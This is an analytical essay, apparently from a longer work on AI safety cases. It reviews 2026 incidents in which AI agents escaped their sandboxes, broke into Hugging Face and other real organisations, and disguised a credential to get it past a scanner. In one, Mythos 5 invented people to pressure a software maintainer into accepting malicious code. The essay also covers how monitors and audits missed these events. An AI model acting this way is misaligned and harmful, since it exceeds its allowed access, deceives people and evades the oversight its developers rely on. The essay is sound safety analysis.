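On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of its long-running model after failures that its tests had missed. In one case, staff had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal messaging system. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and the model followed those instead. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

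In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly said why. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure OpenAI had already seen, but weaker evidence about new kinds.

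The next day, OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion began during a hacking evaluation with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they could get software packages through an OpenAI-run service. From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

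Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had received several warnings before that:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in the package service, and some reaching the internet without permission.
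- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Agents began using a different flaw the next day.

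These warnings matter for two arguments in AI safety cases. Clymer and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts assumes that a developer shuts everything down after catching a serious attempt. OpenAI caught one but was running the evaluations again two days later. Anthropic's April argument about the spread of bad aims relies on monitors or staff seeing the messages that pass between copies of a model. At OpenAI, staff did see the agents' messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant they were. Anthropic's monitoring may be better, but the company's argument also needs evidence that people would understand what they saw and act on it.

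OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another case, in which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment.

### A connection nobody knew about

The Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to review its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open without either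 company's knowledge.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real.

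At first, Anthropic considered these closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It had shown each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to say so, but didn't significantly change what it did. It mostly stopped only when it was told unambiguously that it was on the real internet.

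Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide what the models had done. However, its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. That weakens the safety case for every pathway on Anthropic's list, because the same kind of audit supports the claim that its models are unlikely to attempt any of them.

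### The incident the search missed

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident in that set. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January.

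Reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident, because it wasn't among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

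Finding all four is a useful but small check on the method. A scan that caught each incident half the time would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as one where nothing real was at stake. The wider scan caught that incident, but an AI reviewer could make the same mistake elsewhere.

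### Open internet access at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It wanted to measure what the agents could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

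In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and contained the incident within about an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

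The rate of misbehaviour was 21% in AISI's runs (nine of 43) and about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search (six of 141,006). The rates aren't directly comparable, because all of AISI's runs had open internet access and a hard task that sometimes looked impossible to solve within the rules because of a setup mistake. AISI's runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. Still, the contrast shows how a very low overall rate can hide a high rate in the few situations where a model has both a reason and an opportunity to do harm.

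### Comparing the incidents with the lists

The table below gives the closest heading on Anthropic's lists for each incident.

| Incident | Closest pathway | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model posts results in public | Leaks | The model was following a benchmark's instructions, with no sign that it meant to damage the company |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Persistent rogue internal deployment | The agents gained lasting control of an internal service, but the main target was another company |
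| Claude models break into outside organisations | Self-exfiltration | The models reached outside systems but didn't copy their own weights |
| Mythos 5 tries to plant code during AISI's test | Code backdoors | The code belonged to strangers, and the aim was to pass a test, not to help later models |
| OpenAI's research model gains limited internet access | Self-exfiltration | Internet access is at most an early step towards it |

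None of these is a close match. The nearest heading for the first incident was leaks, which Anthropic had dropped in February. No heading covers a model breaking into an outside organisation. Anthropic did list sabotage at other AI developers, but it meant models damaging the research of developers that were using them.

The individual steps were much more familiar. Stolen credentials and tampered software packages are standard entries in catalogues of attacks by humans, such as ATT&CK, which Google DeepMind's threat list is based on. Dassanayake and colleagues had warned that models might manipulate a developer's employees, though the person Mythos 5 tried to manipulate worked for neither Anthropic nor AISI. Anthropic had reported in April that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored limits to finish a task, which is roughly what happened in all of these incidents.

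### Gaps in the lists, or outside their scope?

One reading is that the lists had a gap, because a model that attacks other organisations could do serious damage without sabotaging research or copying its weights. The same ability would also help with self-exfiltration, which was on the lists, since an escaped model could break into outside computers to keep itself running. In that case, the incidents are a reason to raise the estimates for both self-exfiltration and unlisted routes.

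On the other reading, the lists were never meant to cover such cases. Anthropic (2025) concentrated on models deployed within the company or a major government, while most of the incidents arose in tests. The models were pursuing tasks people had given them, and none came close to causing a catastrophe. The testers had also removed safeguards that models normally have. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

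The lack of a catastrophe is a fair defence, because a list of routes to catastrophe doesn't need an entry for every break-in. The point about assigned tasks is weaker, because Anthropic's own scope had included harmful side effects since April.

Excluding tests is the hardest part to defend. Developers test their most capable models before anyone else can use them, often with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. A safety case that starts only at deployment leaves out a period when the model may have more freedom than at any later time. Feakins similarly criticised safety cases that begin when development has finished.

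A developer might also reply that a model behaves differently when it thinks it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

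On balance, the gap in the lists was mainly in the settings they covered. Anthropic's authors had thought hard about what a model might do while working for the company, but much less about what it might do while the company was testing it.

### Missing routes and false assumptions about barriers

A route is missing from a list if nobody thought of it. People can also list a route but wrongly assume that a barrier blocks it, when the barrier is absent or weaker than they believe. In the earlier inequality, a missing route belongs in U, while a false assumption about a barrier makes one of the R terms too low.

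Anthropic's incidents are the clearest examples of a false assumption. The company had already considered internet access, so a longer list of routes would not have helped. It believed that the test environment prevented access, but the barrier, like the Nimrod's fire suppression system, wasn't there. Testing the connection before the evaluations began could have revealed the problem, and Anthropic names this check as one that would have helped.

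OpenAI had also considered the route, since its network controls were meant to prevent unauthorised connections. But those controls relied on a service with flaws that nobody knew about, which made the problem harder to discover in advance than Anthropic's open connection. Wang and colleagues designed their count of unknown flaws for this situation. By early July, though, agents had already used the service to reach the internet and had taken control of it, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt the service before anyone found the last flaw.

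AISI knowingly gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it didn't anticipate that they would use it to target real people. It hadn't told them not to, because it hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Of the incidents, this one comes closest to a route missing from the list, although AISI was also relying on the model's restraint as a kind of barrier. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

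Whether an incident counts as a failed barrier or a missing route also depends on how detailed the list is. On a list with one entry for "agents reach the internet", OpenAI's case is a failed barrier. In an attack graph that showed each connection separately, the path through the package service might have been missing. A coarse list is easier to complete, but each entry depends on a broader claim about barriers, which can be wrong in more ways.

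Most of the repairs were to barriers. AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, and by 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is a move from trust to control in the terms of Clymer and colleagues.

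AISI also based a test on the incident. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack more often than two earlier OpenAI models, in scenarios where every action was simulated. Anthropic has also added tests based on its own incidents, but expects that other gaps remain.

### From "very low" to "low"

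Axios reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" on 14 August. Anthropic's report covered only the period up to 15 July, but the company had found its first three incidents on 24 July, in time to consider them before publication.

When the new rating came out, Anthropic was still publicly describing the incidents as closer to operational failures. It published a more critical assessment of the models' reasoning in September.

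Anthropic changed the rating without adding a pathway. That makes sense to the extent that the incidents cast doubt on evidence the company had used for all eight pathways, such as its alignment audits. But the August list still had no entry for a model attacking an outside organisation, two weeks after Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had done so.
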